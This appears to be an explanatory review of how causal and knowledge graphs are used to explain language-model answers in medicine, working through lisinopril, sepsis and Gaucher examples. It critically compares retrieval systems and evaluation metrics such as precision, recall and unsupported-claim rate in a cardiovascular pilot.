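# Causal graphs as explanations of language-model answers, and how their quality is assessed for clinicians

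## What a causal graph is and what it is said to explain

A causal graph is a diagram in which arrows join variables, and each arrow stands for a direct effect of one variable on another. Epidemiologists draw these graphs to work out whether a drug or exposure causes an outcome. Developers of medical AI place a causal graph, or a looser relative called a knowledge graph, between a clinician's question and a language model's answer, and present it as an account of how the answer came about. Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs*, sum up the appeal by calling causal graphs "a high-level language for making mechanisms transparent". But a reader cannot tell from the arrows alone whether a graph describes the mechanism of a disease or of a model.

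A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It has learned from a vast body of writing, so it can answer many medical questions without consulting a source. The knowledge it uses to do this is called parametric knowledge. No clinician could follow the arithmetic that produces each token, but many models also write a chain of thought, which is step-by-step text that comes before or with the answer. Sim and Chen (2025), in *Critique of impure reason*, a review of reasoning in medical language models, describe the technique as a way to break a problem into intermediate steps and warn that the steps can be wrong.

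*Knowledge-Augmented Long-CoT Generation for Complex Biomolecular Reasoning* (2025) has an example about lisinopril, a common blood pressure drug. The model has to choose which of several diseases the drug can treat. It writes that lisinopril inhibits ACE (angiotensin-converting enzyme), that ACE belongs to the pathway that produces the hormone angiotensin II, and that only one disease on the list, heart attack, has a link to that pathway. A causal graph strips the same pharmacology down to five variables:

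lisinopril → ACE activity → renin-angiotensin activity → blood pressure → cardiovascular events

The renin-angiotensin system is a set of hormones and enzymes that raises blood pressure. Cardiovascular events include heart attacks and strokes. The first arrow is negative because the drug blocks the enzyme. The other three are positive, so a fall in each variable lowers the next.

Missing arrows in a causal graph matter as much as the ones drawn. Leaving out a direct arrow from lisinopril to cardiovascular events in this graph means assuming that the drug protects the heart only by lowering blood pressure, which cardiologists have long debated. Most causal graphs also cannot contain loops, so they are usually called directed acyclic graphs. But the body has feedback loops. When blood pressure drops, for example, the kidneys release more renin, so the graph should have an arrow running backwards.

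A knowledge graph stores facts as triples of subject, relation and object, and only some of the relations are causal. *Framework for Grounding Healthcare LLMs in a Causal Knowledge Graph* (Mumtaz, Noor and Ahmed, 2026) presents one built for heart medicine, with the lisinopril chain as its worked example. Of the graph's 257 assertions, 147 use the relation "causes increase in" or "causes decrease in", and another 26 list possible adverse effects. The remaining 84 record other kinds of fact, such as what a drug targets, when a doctor should avoid it, or that two things are associated. The lisinopril chain itself starts with "targets" and "participates in", neither of which gives a direction of effect. Its third link, read alone, means that renin-angiotensin activity lowers blood pressure, which is backwards, so the chain makes sense only if the reader treats the drug as the subject of every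 link.

### "Associated with" and "causes"

The two relations can be used to answer different questions. Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed much of the modern theory of causal graphs, sorts such questions into three layers. *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy* gives the notation for each.

Association, P(y | x), is how likely y is among the cases where we see x. A hospital's records might show more heart attacks among patients on lisinopril than among everyone else, because doctors prescribe it to people whose hearts are already at risk. Intervention, P(y | do(x)), is how likely y would be if we set x ourselves. A randomised trial can show whether giving the drug to a group of patients with high blood pressure would reduce their heart attacks, and its result may be the opposite of what the records suggest. A counterfactual, P(y<sub>x</sub> | x′, y′), concerns how something that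 has already happened might have gone differently. Suppose a patient went without lisinopril (x′) and had a stroke (y′). Would the stroke have happened on the drug (x)? Trials alone cannot settle this, because nobody can observe the same patient over the same period both with and without the drug. A model that can answer counterfactual questions can also answer questions about interventions and associations, but the reverse does not hold.

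Causal graphs earn their keep where the layers disagree. Sim and Chen mention the observed link between paracetamol and wheezing in children, which viral infections might explain, since a child with a virus may both take paracetamol and wheeze. Suppose, with invented figures, that half of all children have a virus, that 80% of those children and 20% of the others take paracetamol, and that 30% of infected children and 5% of the others wheeze whether they take it or not. Then 25% of the paracetamol group wheeze, against 10% of the rest, although the drug does nothing. A graph with arrows from the virus to both paracetamol and wheezing tells the analyst to compare like with like, and then to average over the virus (v):

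P(wheeze | do(paracetamol)) = Σ<sub>v</sub> P(wheeze | paracetamol, v) P(v)

This gives 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 5% = 17.5% with the drug, and the same sum gives 17.5% without it. The choice to average over the virus is based on the graph, not the percentages, and so depends on whoever drew the graph.

### Where the graph comes from

The causal graph in a medical question-answering system could come from a panel of doctors, the language model itself, a second program that reads the model's prose, or a researcher experimenting on the model. Graphs from these four sources are quite different things, even when they look identical.

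A supplied graph comes from outside the model. Software retrieves it from a database and puts it in the prompt, as in the study by Mumtaz and colleagues. At best, a supplied graph shows what information the model was given and, if changing the graph changes the answer, that the answer depended on it. Its presence alone establishes very little. Mumtaz and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 on 80 treatment scenarios, once with no graph and once with each of three kinds of graph context. The model chose an appropriate treatment 94.8% of the time with no graph, and between 80.8% and 88.6% of the time with one. This is weak evidence that graphs do harm, because all three graph versions scored zero on the scenarios with deliberately incomplete evidence, and that one category is enough to account for every error of the best version. The results are rather better evidence that the model could have produced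 most of the right answers from parametric knowledge alone.

A written graph is one that the model writes as its own reasoning. Each new token depends on the text before it, so a graph can shape the answer only if the model writes it first. At best, a written graph shows steps that the model actually worked through, but it might equally accompany an answer that was already settled. These kinds of graph can overlap. When the prompt of Mumtaz and colleagues includes the correct causal pathway, the model can get full marks for its written pathway by copying the identifiers from the prompt.

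Extracted graphs are made later still, by a program that turns the model's finished prose into nodes and arrows. Patel (2026), in *Clinical Reasoning Graphs*, did this for 750 diagnostic write-ups, produced by five models from 50 published hospital cases using three styles of prompt. Such a graph can show at most the structure of the prose. If the prose misrepresents how the model reached its diagnosis, so does the graph, and the extraction step can add further mistakes. Patel found that pairs of models that were both right had graphs about as similar as pairs that were both wrong, so the shape of the written argument gave little indication of whether the diagnosis was correct.

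Only an inferred graph is meant to show how the model itself works. Researchers estimate it by changing something in the input or inside the model and observing how the output changes. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku the case of a woman 30 weeks pregnant with upper abdominal pain, a headache, high blood pressure and mildly raised liver enzymes, and had it name the one other symptom to ask about. It answered "visual disturbances", a warning sign of preeclampsia, a dangerous disorder of pregnancy. The word "preeclampsia" appeared nowhere in the prompt, yet the inferred graph ran from the symptoms through internal features for preeclampsia to the answer. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model's top suggestion changed to decreased appetite, which fits the rival diagnosis of a bile duct or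 gallbladder disorder. An experiment like this can reveal part of what produced an answer, which the other three kinds of graph cannot do by themselves. It is also difficult, and Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Correct, faithful, useful

A cardiologist who approves the lisinopril chain has checked its medical correctness, that is, whether its nodes and arrows agree with medical knowledge. This approval does not show whether the chain is faithful, that is, whether it represents what actually produced the model's answer. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They argue that humans should not judge faithfulness at all, because anyone able to see whether an explanation matches the model's reasoning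 would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also argue that faithfulness should be measured by degree, because every explanation simplifies and would fail a strict yes-or-no test.

Plausibility is easy to achieve. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that the way developers train language models favours explanations that sound right over explanations that are faithful. Plausibility also differs from correctness, since a wrong arrow can look sensible to a hurried reader. An explanation is useful if it improves what the reader does, for example by helping them make the right diagnosis or catch the model's error. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, calls this utility and treats utility, plausibility and faithfulness as separate dimensions of quality.

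The lisinopril graph can pass one of these tests and fail another. A system might recommend lisinopril for a 62-year-old with high blood pressure and show the five-variable chain next to the recommendation. Every arrow in the chain may be sound pharmacology, but the model may have gone straight from "high blood pressure" to "lisinopril" because the two terms often appear together in its training text, without ever representing the enzyme or the hormones. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) draws the same contrast in the preeclampsia case, between a direct route from the prompt's words to the answer and an indirect route through the diagnosis. If the model took the direct route to lisinopril, the graph played no part in the answer, and deleting the chain or reversing its arrows would not change the recommendation.

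Now suppose careful experiments show the opposite, and the model did reason through ACE, the hormones and blood pressure. The graph is then faithful as well as correct, but a busy clinician may still get nothing from it, because she learned how ACE inhibitors work as a student. Her prescription could change if the patient is pregnant (the drug class is contraindicated), already has high potassium (the drug can raise it further), or would stop taking the tablets because of a dry cough, but the chain includes none of these factors. Inferred graphs can also be very hard to read. Lindsey and colleagues say their own interactive display takes some time to master, and Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues object that accounts of neurons and circuits are often a poor match for the explanations people need.

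Correctness and faithfulness can even conflict. In the worked example of Mumtaz and colleagues, the model recommends lisinopril and adds that it lowers LDL cholesterol, which the retrieved graph does not support. If that claim had helped to produce the recommendation, a faithful graph would have to include an arrow from lisinopril to LDL. A medical reviewer would mark the arrow as an error, but it would be useful because it would expose a bad reason behind a good answer. Removing the arrow would improve the graph's score on correctness but hide the problem.

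A useful explanation is not necessarily faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would quickly learn to trust the answers with highlighted words and would make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the system works.

### Causes of the illness and causes of the score

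Even a perfectly faithful explanation can mislead a clinician who confuses what raised the model's score with what is happening in the patient's body. CHAI's *Causality in Explainable AI*, from a British research hub on causality in healthcare AI, gives the example of a system that flags a patient as at risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, with low blood pressure as the leading factor. The explanation covers only the score, but a clinician might conclude from it that sepsis lowered the patient's blood pressure. If the drug lisinopril lowered it instead, that conclusion is false, even though low blood pressure did raise the sepsis score.

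In a patient with sepsis, the illness causes the low blood pressure, but in the model the arrow runs the other way, from the low blood pressure to the score. The same reversal is built into the inferred graphs of Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues, who had models sort patient descriptions into migraine, sinusitis and influenza. They require every arrow at the prediction to point into it, so a headache can lead to "migraine". This is right for a model classifying text, but if the graph were read as a description of the patient, it would mean that headaches cause migraine.

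Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, show how much the two sets of causes can differ. They simulated 20,000 patients under causal rules they had chosen, so the true causes of kidney disease were known. They then trained a model to predict the disease from smoking, hypertension, age and insulin prescription. The model predicted well, and they applied SHAP, a popular method that divides a prediction among its inputs. SHAP ranked insulin as the strongest predictor, though insulin had no effect on the kidneys in the simulation. Diabetes caused both the disease and the prescriptions, but the model had no data on diabetes. Greater age raised the risk but appeared to lower it, because the data covered only hospital patients and age was itself a reason for being in hospital. Smoking, a real cause, ranked last because hypertension already provided most of the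 same information. A doctor who concluded from the SHAP result that insulin caused the disease, and stopped the prescription, would probably make the patient worse.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists causal interpretations of scores from methods like SHAP in published papers, including the claim that a given feature "caused the prediction". Standard attribution scores do not support that claim without strong further assumptions. A clinician can therefore misread a score as showing what caused the output, and also mistake a cause of the output for a cause of the disease. A proper inferred graph, tested by experiments on the model, can guard against the first error but not the second. It may make the second more tempting, because doctors are used to reading arrows between medical terms as statements about the body.

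## Choosing how a graph enters the answer

A developer who wants a graph next to a medical answer can retrieve one and put it in the prompt, have the model draft one, or train the model on examples that contain graphs. Each choice gives a clinician something different to trace. The papers on these systems mostly promise more transparent or interpretable answers, but their evaluations mainly measured accuracy.

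Many of the systems build on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a collection of documents for passages that resemble the question and adds them to the prompt. But the passages that most resemble the question are not always the most relevant. *CARA* (2026) gives the example of a short record, "Allergy: amoxicillin", that shares no words with the question but decides the answer. With a graph, the software can instead start from a concept in the question and follow its links.

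### Retrieving paths through a medical knowledge graph

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Medical Knowledge Graphs Into Large Language Models for Diagnosis Prediction*, built a system called DR.KNOWS that suggests diagnoses from the notes hospital doctors write each day. Its graph comes from the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), a US government collection of medical vocabularies with 4.5 million concepts and 15 million relations. The relations are of 270 kinds, and a physician on the team kept the 107 most relevant to diagnosis, such as "causative agent of". The system then works as follows:

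1. A program picks out the medical concepts in the note, such as fever, cough and sepsis.
2. The program looks up each concept's neighbours in the graph.
3. A neural network, trained on notes with known diagnoses, scores each path by how well it fits the patient and keeps the best few.
4. The search moves one link further out from those, and stops there.
5. The winning paths go into the prompt as text with arrows, next to the note, and the language model writes its diagnoses and its reasoning.

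In the paper's example, the search starts from fever, cough and sepsis and arrives at "pneumonia and influenza" and "respiratory distress syndrome".

Gao and colleagues present the paths as a step towards explainable diagnosis. They mainly measured how well the model's diagnoses matched those doctors had recorded, using an F-score, which combines the share of predicted diagnoses that are correct with the share of correct diagnoses that the model found. When the prompt included five worked examples, adding the paths raised the score of GPT-3.5, an old model, from a low 20.96 to 26.02 out of 100. With no worked examples, the score rose from 16.04 to 18.21, but the overlap with the doctors' wording fell from 19.77 to 15.49. Two medical professionals also rated the model's written reasoning, but they did not test whether the paths let a reader trace a diagnosis.

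Gao and colleagues report errors that give some reason to doubt it. In one case, a path ran from "drug allergy" to an allergy to dimetindene, an antihistamine, although the note recorded no known drug allergies. Another path in the same case led to the correct diagnosis, cirrhosis of the liver, but the model left it out. A clinician who saw that path would learn what the software had retrieved but be misled about what the model had used. This is likely to happen often, because a model that used the paths well would have to ignore most of them. In the best-scoring setup on the intensive-care notes, only about 19% of the concepts the path ranker chose matched a recorded diagnosis.

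### Building causal chains from documents

UMLS covers all of medicine, and many of its relations are not causal. Parekh, Jiang and Han (2025), in *CC-RAG*, instead built a small causal graph for one disease. They gave 20 documents on Gaucher disease, an inherited enzyme deficiency, to GPT-4o, which extracted 419 triples of cause, relation and effect. The system joined these into a directed acyclic graph. Software matches a question's key terms to nodes in the graph, and a language model decides whether the question is about effects or causes. The search then follows the arrows forwards for effects or backwards for causes. The model picks the chain that best fits the question and writes an answer with a justification. Asked why the spleen and liver swell in Gaucher disease, CC-RAG answered that the missing enzyme lets a fatty substance build up in those organs, which enlarges them.

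A chain like this is easy to follow but hard to check, because CC-RAG does not yet link claims to their sources, a feature the paper leaves for future versions. Extraction can also produce arrows that are not causal. In the paper's showcase, the question is how susceptibility genes affect the timely treatment of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. CC-RAG answers with a chain in which the genes trigger a rare form of type 1 diabetes, the diabetes "necessitates" diagnosis, and early diagnosis "is critical for" timely treatment. Needing a diagnosis does not cause an early one, so the middle link is not causal. A rival system that used triples written by human annotators replied that it had too little causal information to answer. Parekh and colleagues count this reply as a failure, though it was arguably better than CC-RAG's.

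The CC-RAG paper concludes that causal structure makes answers "more accurate and interpretable". Its automatic measures were similarity to a reference chain, conciseness and variety of vocabulary, and the last two tend to favour short answers. Interpretability appeared only in the instructions to the judges, who had to pick the best answer for accuracy, interpretability and conciseness together. Three human reviewers, whose expertise the paper does not state, preferred CC-RAG on 13 of the 25 Gaucher questions and ordinary RAG on 6. Their votes do not show which of the three qualities they were rewarding.

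Luo, Zhang and Li (2025), in *Causal Graphs Meet Thoughts*, filtered SemMedDB, an existing database of medical relations, to keep the causal ones. The model first writes a chain of thought in short steps, and software then looks for a causal path between the medical terms in each step and the next. If it finds none, it searches the unfiltered graph. The model receives the paths along with its original steps, then answers. Because the search looks for links between terms the model has already written, it may find support for a wrong step.

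The full method raised GPT-4o's precision on one set of exam questions from 85.5% to 92.9%. A version without the chain of thought or the preference for causal links reached 91.8%, so most of the gain came from using a graph. Luo and colleagues left out questions that did not match the causal graph, which favours the method. They describe the results as more interpretable but report only precision, recall and F-scores.

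More recent models still benefit from retrieved paths. In *An evidence-weighted knowledge framework with path-aware reasoning for personalized lifestyle management*, Kang, Xu and colleagues (2026) extracted about 202,000 relations from 170,000 research abstracts on lifestyle and chronic disease. On 521 questions, GPT-5.2 answered 46.1% correctly without retrieval, 72.2% with retrieved text, 81.0% with loose triples and 88.1% with the three best paths. Every relation links to its source abstracts, so a clinician could look up the evidence for an arrow, which CC-RAG does not allow.

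Each relation also has a confidence score. A study gets a weight w according to its design, for example 0.90 for a randomised trial and 0.45 for a cross-sectional survey, and the weights combine like this:

confidence = 1 − (1 − w<sub>1</sub>)(1 − w<sub>2</sub>) … (1 − w<sub>n</sub>)

A path's score is the geometric mean of the scores along it. The formula for combining studies treats them as independent, so four surveys get 1 − 0.55<sup>4</sup>, or about 0.91, and outrank one randomised trial. But surveys can share a bias. If four surveys all overlooked the virus in the paracetamol example, a false causal link would look better supported than a link from a trial. "Associated with" is the most common relation in this graph, at 24.1% of the total. Kang and colleagues say the paths make answers transparent and traceable, but the experts they recruited scored accuracy, relevance, completeness,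 professionalism and clarity of language, which don't measure whether a reader could trace an answer to its evidence.

### "Causal" retrieval without a graph

The word "causal" in a system's name does not guarantee that there is a causal graph inside. In *CARA*, "causally relevant" evidence means evidence that is needed to answer the question, whether or not it has to do with cause and effect. Wang, Khatibi and Rahmani (2025), in *MedCoT-RAG*, describe "causal-aware retrieval", which ranks each document d for a question q by

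s(d, q) = α · sim(q, d) + β · ψ(d)

Here sim(q, d) is how closely the document resembles the question, α and β are weights, and ψ(d) is the causal score. The system computes ψ by counting keywords and phrases such as "causes", "leads to" and "mediates", adjusted for the document's length. A document therefore gets the same causal score whatever the clinician asks. Keyword matching would also have trouble distinguishing "smoking causes cancer" from "no evidence that vaccination causes autism". The system then puts the top five documents into a prompt with instructions to identify the clinical features, explain the mechanisms, weigh the possible diagnoses and reach a decision. The reader receives a chain of thought under four headings, without a graph.

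MedCoT-RAG is much more accurate than basic RAG. With Llama 3 8B, a small open model, it scored 70.1% on US medical licensing questions, against 56.5% for basic RAG. The gains on the three benchmarks were 13.6, 5.7 and 11.0 percentage points, which are hard to reconcile with the abstract's "up to 10.3%". Against the strongest competitor, RAG², the lead on one benchmark was only 0.1 points. The paper also doesn't test the retrieval and prompt changes separately, so the four-step prompt might account for the entire gain.

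The abstract lists interpretability among the improvements. The paper's only support for this is a "qualitative inspection of model outputs", in which the answers followed the steps of clinical reasoning. But the prompt required those steps, so the inspection shows only that the model followed the required format.

### Having the model draft the graph

DocCHA, from Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *DocCHA*, is a chatbot that interviews a patient and drafts a graph of its diagnostic reasoning. It first asks about symptoms and medical history. The model then links these to a diagnosis with arrows, and the system gives the whole graph a confidence score:

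C = 0.4 × coherence + 0.3 × plausibility + 0.3 × entailment

Coherence is a language model's score for how well the steps read in sequence. Plausibility is the share of arrows that match known relations in medical databases such as UMLS. Entailment is how strongly a classifier judges that each step follows from the one before. If a draft has five arrows, two of them in the databases, with a coherence of 0.9 and an entailment of 0.7, then C = 0.36 + 0.12 + 0.21 = 0.69. With no database support, the same draft would get 0.57, so high coherence and entailment can largely offset a lack of medical support.

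When C is too low, the system finds the weakest arrow and asks the patient about it, for instance whether one symptom came before another. This is useful because the answer could change the diagnosis. Identifying the weakest arrow also gives readers a specific claim to dispute. But the model is instructed to infer the most likely diagnosis before it constructs the graph. The first draft of the graph therefore justifies a guess the model has already made, and the graph can affect the diagnosis only through the patient's answers to later questions.

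The arrows also make sense only as steps from evidence to conclusion, not as medical causes, although the prompt defines an arrow from A to B as "A leads to B". In the paper's example, a 27-month-old has a repeated fever. Arrows run from the findings to "viral (not bacterial) infection", and from there to a viral upper respiratory infection. The findings include that the child has had no blood test and is taking cefixime, an antibiotic. Read causally, the graph would mean that the antibiotic and the missing blood test helped cause the viral infection.

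Liu and colleagues tested DocCHA on translated Chinese consultations, with a language model using the real transcript to play the patient. On a set of 100 children's cases, DocCHA raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 90.7% to 95.9%. Removing the graph module lowered accuracy to 94.3%, a difference of one or two cases. In the abstract, they report an improvement of over 30% in symptom recall, but the share of relevant facts the system drew out rose only from 52.1% to 54.5%. They call the graphs interpretable and say that conclusions become less interpretable without them, but they report no measure of interpretability and no evaluation by human readers.

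Other researchers make the written graph executable, so that a program computes the answer from it, or merge many reasoning traces into one graph. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Causal Reasoning*, Li, Shen and colleagues (2025) instead fine-tuned a model, which means training an existing model further on chosen examples. Each example has a question, a causal graph, reasoning that refers to the graph, and an answer. The questions come from CLadder, a set of puzzles about causes and probabilities in made-up worlds, such as one where a husband and wife may each set an alarm clock. Another model, DeepSeek-R1, wrote the graphs and reasoning, and the researchers kept 6,357 examples whose answers were right. They then shuffled the order of nodes and arrows to produce 25,368 examples.

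As a control, the experiment also trained models on questions and answers without graphs. Llama 3.1 8B scored at best 72.9% on CLadder with prompting alone, 87.3% after training without graphs, and 95.3% after training with them. Practice on the puzzles accounts for much of the improvement, but the graphs and reasoning added another 8 points. For the DeepSeek version of Llama, practice without graphs made almost no difference, and training with graphs added about 18 points. The benefit was much smaller elsewhere. On a test of spotting made-up content, where guessing would get about half right, Llama's score rose from 51.7% to 54.9%.

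It is unclear how much of this would carry over to medicine. A CLadder question states which variables affect which, so the model mostly has to copy the arrows correctly, but a patient's notes don't spell out these relationships. The training also rewards the model for predicting each token of the graph, the reasoning and the answer, but does not penalise it for ignoring the graph when it answers. Li and colleagues say the method makes models more trustworthy, but they had GPT-4o-mini score the graphs for quality, and no people used the graphs to check an answer.

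### From better answers to better explanations

If adding paths to the prompt makes more answers correct, then the paths, or something else added with them, must have affected some of the answers. This makes it reasonable to infer some transparency from accuracy, but the improvement is an average across answers. It does not show which path, if any, affected the answer for a particular patient. Clinicians might also understand the answers no better than before, even if more of them are correct.

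*Beyond the Parameters* (2026), a survey of retrieval methods, reports that causal retrieval seems to improve "answer faithfulness". In retrieval research, this term usually means that the answer agrees with the retrieved text, not that the text produced it. The term therefore makes it easier for readers to infer causation from agreement without noticing.

Scores for traceability can also favour graphs by design. Mumtaz and colleagues ask the model to cite the identifiers of the facts behind its answer, but without a graph in the prompt there are no identifiers to cite, so the model must leave the fields blank or invent them. A fairer test would compare what readers can do with the answer when they have the graph and when they don't. *Causal-Enhanced AI Agents for Medical Research Screening* (2026) at least asks, separately from accuracy, whether clinicians find graph explanations more trustworthy,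 interpretable and useful than text summaries.

### Causal features and clinical prediction

Even the gains in accuracy depend on the task. In *REACT-LLM*, Wang, You and colleagues tested whether causal information helps language models predict outcomes for hospital patients. They used intensive-care records with more than 250 variables per patient and seven outcomes, including death in hospital, sepsis and readmission within 30 days. Three causal discovery algorithms, which estimate causal arrows from patterns in data, selected the variables that seemed to cause each outcome directly or indirectly. Six language models then predicted the outcomes from those variables alone.

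The shorter lists often made the predictions worse. No algorithm helped consistently, though GES improved the results of three open models. The researchers also had the language models edit the lists. With the edited GES list, Gemini 2 Pro had an average AUROC of 0.640 on one dataset, against 0.657 with all the variables. AUROC is the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a patient who had the outcome than to one who did not, so 0.5 is guessing. The small model Qwen3-8B did slightly better with the edited list (0.645) than with all the variables (0.637).

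The results were probably poor for two reasons. First, many causal discovery methods assume that the data include every common cause, which hospital records rarely do. Second, a variable can predict an outcome well without causing it, as insulin prescriptions did for kidney disease in the simulation by Carriero and colleagues. Removing such variables leaves a list with a larger share of causes but makes the forecast less accurate.

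These results are compatible with the gains from DR.KNOWS and the lifestyle graph, because those systems use the graph to add medical facts to the prompt. Wang, You and colleagues instead removed patient data and never showed the models any arrows. They also tested models that are well behind the current ones. Still, their results are evidence against the general assumption that a more causal input produces a better answer. A hospital that wants the most accurate risk score may have to use predictors that would be misleading in an explanation.

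### Costs and trade-offs

*Beyond the Parameters* lists the usual drawbacks of retrieving from graphs: they take a lot of resources to build, go out of date, mix up entities with similar names, and contain many links that are associations rather than causes. Some of the work of building them may be avoidable. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) found that causal graphs restricted to a fixed set of expert concepts matched the best general-purpose graphs on medical text at a fraction of the size, though they did worse on novels. Searching a finished graph can also be quick. CC-RAG took 1.1 seconds per question about Gaucher disease, compared with 2.4 seconds for ordinary RAG.

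| System | Source of the graph | What a reader can trace | Main cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR.KNOWS | UMLS, filtered by a physician | Paths from the patient's note to candidate diagnoses | Training a path ranker on notes with known diagnoses | Irrelevant paths, or a correct path that the model ignores |
| CC-RAG | Triples that GPT-4o extracts from chosen documents | The chain offered as justification, without its sources | Choosing documents and extracting triples for each topic | Arrows that are not causal, joined into a plausible chain |
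| Evidence-weighted lifestyle graph | Triples extracted from research abstracts | Paths, with the studies behind each link | Processing and checking 170,000 abstracts | Repeated associations that score like strong causal evidence |
| MedCoT-RAG | None | Retrieved documents and a four-step chain of thought | Indexing a large medical library | Causal wording mistaken for causal evidence |
| DocCHA | The model, during the conversation | Steps from symptoms to diagnosis, and the weakest of them | Extra model calls and questions to the patient | A graph that justifies an earlier guess |
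| Causal-graph fine-tuning | The model, after training on puzzles | A graph and reasoning written before the answer | Making training examples and retraining the model | Skill that may not carry over to medicine |

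## Checking the graph against medical knowledge

To check whether a graph is medically correct, a reviewer needs a reference, such as a graph drawn by specialists, a medical database or the results of experiments. The reviewer matches the graph's nodes to terms in the reference that mean the same thing, then counts the causal links found in both. The result depends heavily on how the reviewer matches the terms and how good the reference is.

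### Precision, recall and unsupported claims

Three numbers summarise the count:

- precision = correct arrows ÷ all arrows in the graph being checked
- recall = correct arrows ÷ all arrows in the reference
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Wrong arrows lower precision, missing arrows lower recall, and F1 is high only if both precision and recall are high. For example, a graph with an arrow between every pair of nodes would have perfect recall but very poor precision.

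Mumtaz and colleagues illustrate the scoring with the case of a 62-year-old with high blood pressure. Their reference is the four-arrow chain from lisinopril to cardiovascular events. In the example answer, the model recommends lisinopril because the drug blocks the production of angiotensin II, which lowers blood pressure and so prevents cardiovascular events. The scorer finds three of the four arrows and marks the link from ACE to the renin-angiotensin system as missing. Precision is therefore 3/3 = 1.00, recall is 3/4 = 0.75, and F1 is 2 × 1.00 × 0.75 ÷ 1.75 = 0.857. A doctor might have given credit for the fourth arrow, since angiotensin II is the main hormone in that system.

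The unsupported-claim rate is the share of the model's causal claims that match nothing in the part of the graph retrieved for the case. The example answer makes four claims, and the one about lisinopril lowering LDL cholesterol has no match, so the rate is 0.25. The LDL claim does not affect precision, because the scorer counts only arrows that have an identifier in the graph, and an invented claim has none. If the LDL claim counted as a fourth arrow, precision and F1 would both fall to 0.75.

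An unsupported claim can still be true. For example, ACE inhibitors can cause angioedema, a dangerous swelling of the face and throat. If the retrieved facts left that out, a correct warning about it would raise the unsupported-claim rate.

Evidence accuracy is the share of cited sources that the graph lists as supporting the claims the model relied on. The example answer cites only the HOPE trial and scores 1.00. But HOPE tested ramipril, another ACE inhibitor, and its investigators attributed only a small part of the benefit to lower blood pressure. The trial is therefore weak support for a causal chain in which the drug helps entirely by lowering blood pressure. The perfect score means only that the citation matches the graph's records.

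### The cardiovascular pilot

The graph in this pilot has 257 assertions about 117 drugs, diseases and other entities, with links to 15 evidence sources. A program used it to generate 80 scenarios, ten in each of eight categories, such as confounded associations, contraindications and incomplete evidence. GPT-5.4 answered every scenario under four conditions:

- with no graph
- with a knowledge graph of indications, associations and side effects, but no mechanism
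- with a causal graph of the pathway from treatment to outcome
- with both

Seven of the 320 responses were missing or incomplete, which left 313 to score.

| Measure | No graph | Knowledge graph | Causal graph | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scored responses | 77 | 79 | 78 | 79 |
| Treatment accuracy | 0.948 | 0.873 | 0.808 | 0.886 |
| Arrow precision | undefined | 0.522 | 0.808 | 0.806 |
| Arrow recall | 0.000 | 0.785 | 0.808 | 0.886 |
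| Arrow F1 | undefined | 0.579 | 0.808 | 0.838 |
| Evidence accuracy | undefined | 0.705 | 0.679 | 0.738 |
| Unsupported-claim rate | undefined | 0.259 | 0.192 | 0.114 |

We can't safely conclude that graphs made the model's treatment choices worse or that combining the two kinds of graph gave the best explanations, although the results suggest both at face value.

The drop in accuracy comes largely from the scenarios with incomplete evidence, where every response with a graph scored zero. These responses correctly stated that the evidence was insufficient, but they were marked wrong for not naming a particular treatment. The reported rates imply nine such failures in each graph condition. Without them, the model was right in 70 of 70 cases with both graphs, 69 of 70 with the knowledge graph alone and 63 of 69 with the causal graph alone. The no-graph condition had ten of these scenarios,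 and leaving them out gives between 63 and 67 correct out of 67. Only the causal-graph condition still looks worse. Its accuracy was 0.400 on scenarios with several pathways, which would account for all six of its remaining errors.

The arrow scores cannot show that graphs improved the explanations. Without a graph, the model had no identifiers to cite, so it might have explained the pharmacology perfectly and still had a recall of zero. A specialist could have made the comparison fairer by matching the model's prose to the reference arrows in all four conditions.

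The high scores with a causal graph may also reflect copying, since the prompt for one lisinopril scenario listed the four correct identifiers in order. Accuracy, precision, recall and F1 were all 0.808 (63 out of 78), and the unsupported-claim rate was the remaining 0.192. Each response seems to have been either entirely right or entirely wrong, as would happen if the model picked a treatment and copied the pathway next to it.

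The knowledge-graph result is harder to explain. That prompt was supposed to leave out the mechanism, yet the model recovered 78.5% of the arrows, and it could hardly have produced an identifier such as "ASR_0010" by chance. Perhaps many of the correct pathways consisted of facts that were in the prompt.

The same graph also supplied the prompts, the scenarios and the correct answers, so the scores can't be used to find mistakes in the graph. For instance, a model gets full marks for copying the backwards link from renin-angiotensin activity to blood pressure. Two medical annotators checked the graph's entities, but the paper describes no similar check of its arrows. The answers can also be questionable. The worked example marks an ACE inhibitor as the single preferred drug and cites the JNC-8 guideline, which ranks diuretics and calcium-channel blockers equally with ACE inhibitors for most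 patients.

Mumtaz and colleagues present the study as a demonstration of their scoring method and do not claim that any condition is best. The study shows that GPT-5.4 can usually return a correct pathway when given one. Researchers can change the graph to test the separate question of whether the pathway influenced the choice of treatment.

### When the reference uses different words

A graph is harder to score when the prompt doesn't supply identifiers, because someone has to match the graph's terms to the reference. In *MedG–KRP*, Rosenbaum, Jiang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4, Llama 3 70B and PalmyraMed 70B (a version of Llama trained further on medicine) draw graphs for 20 conditions, from asthma to Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease. Each model listed up to three causes and three effects of the condition, did the same for each new concept, and then checked every pair of concepts for further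 causal links.

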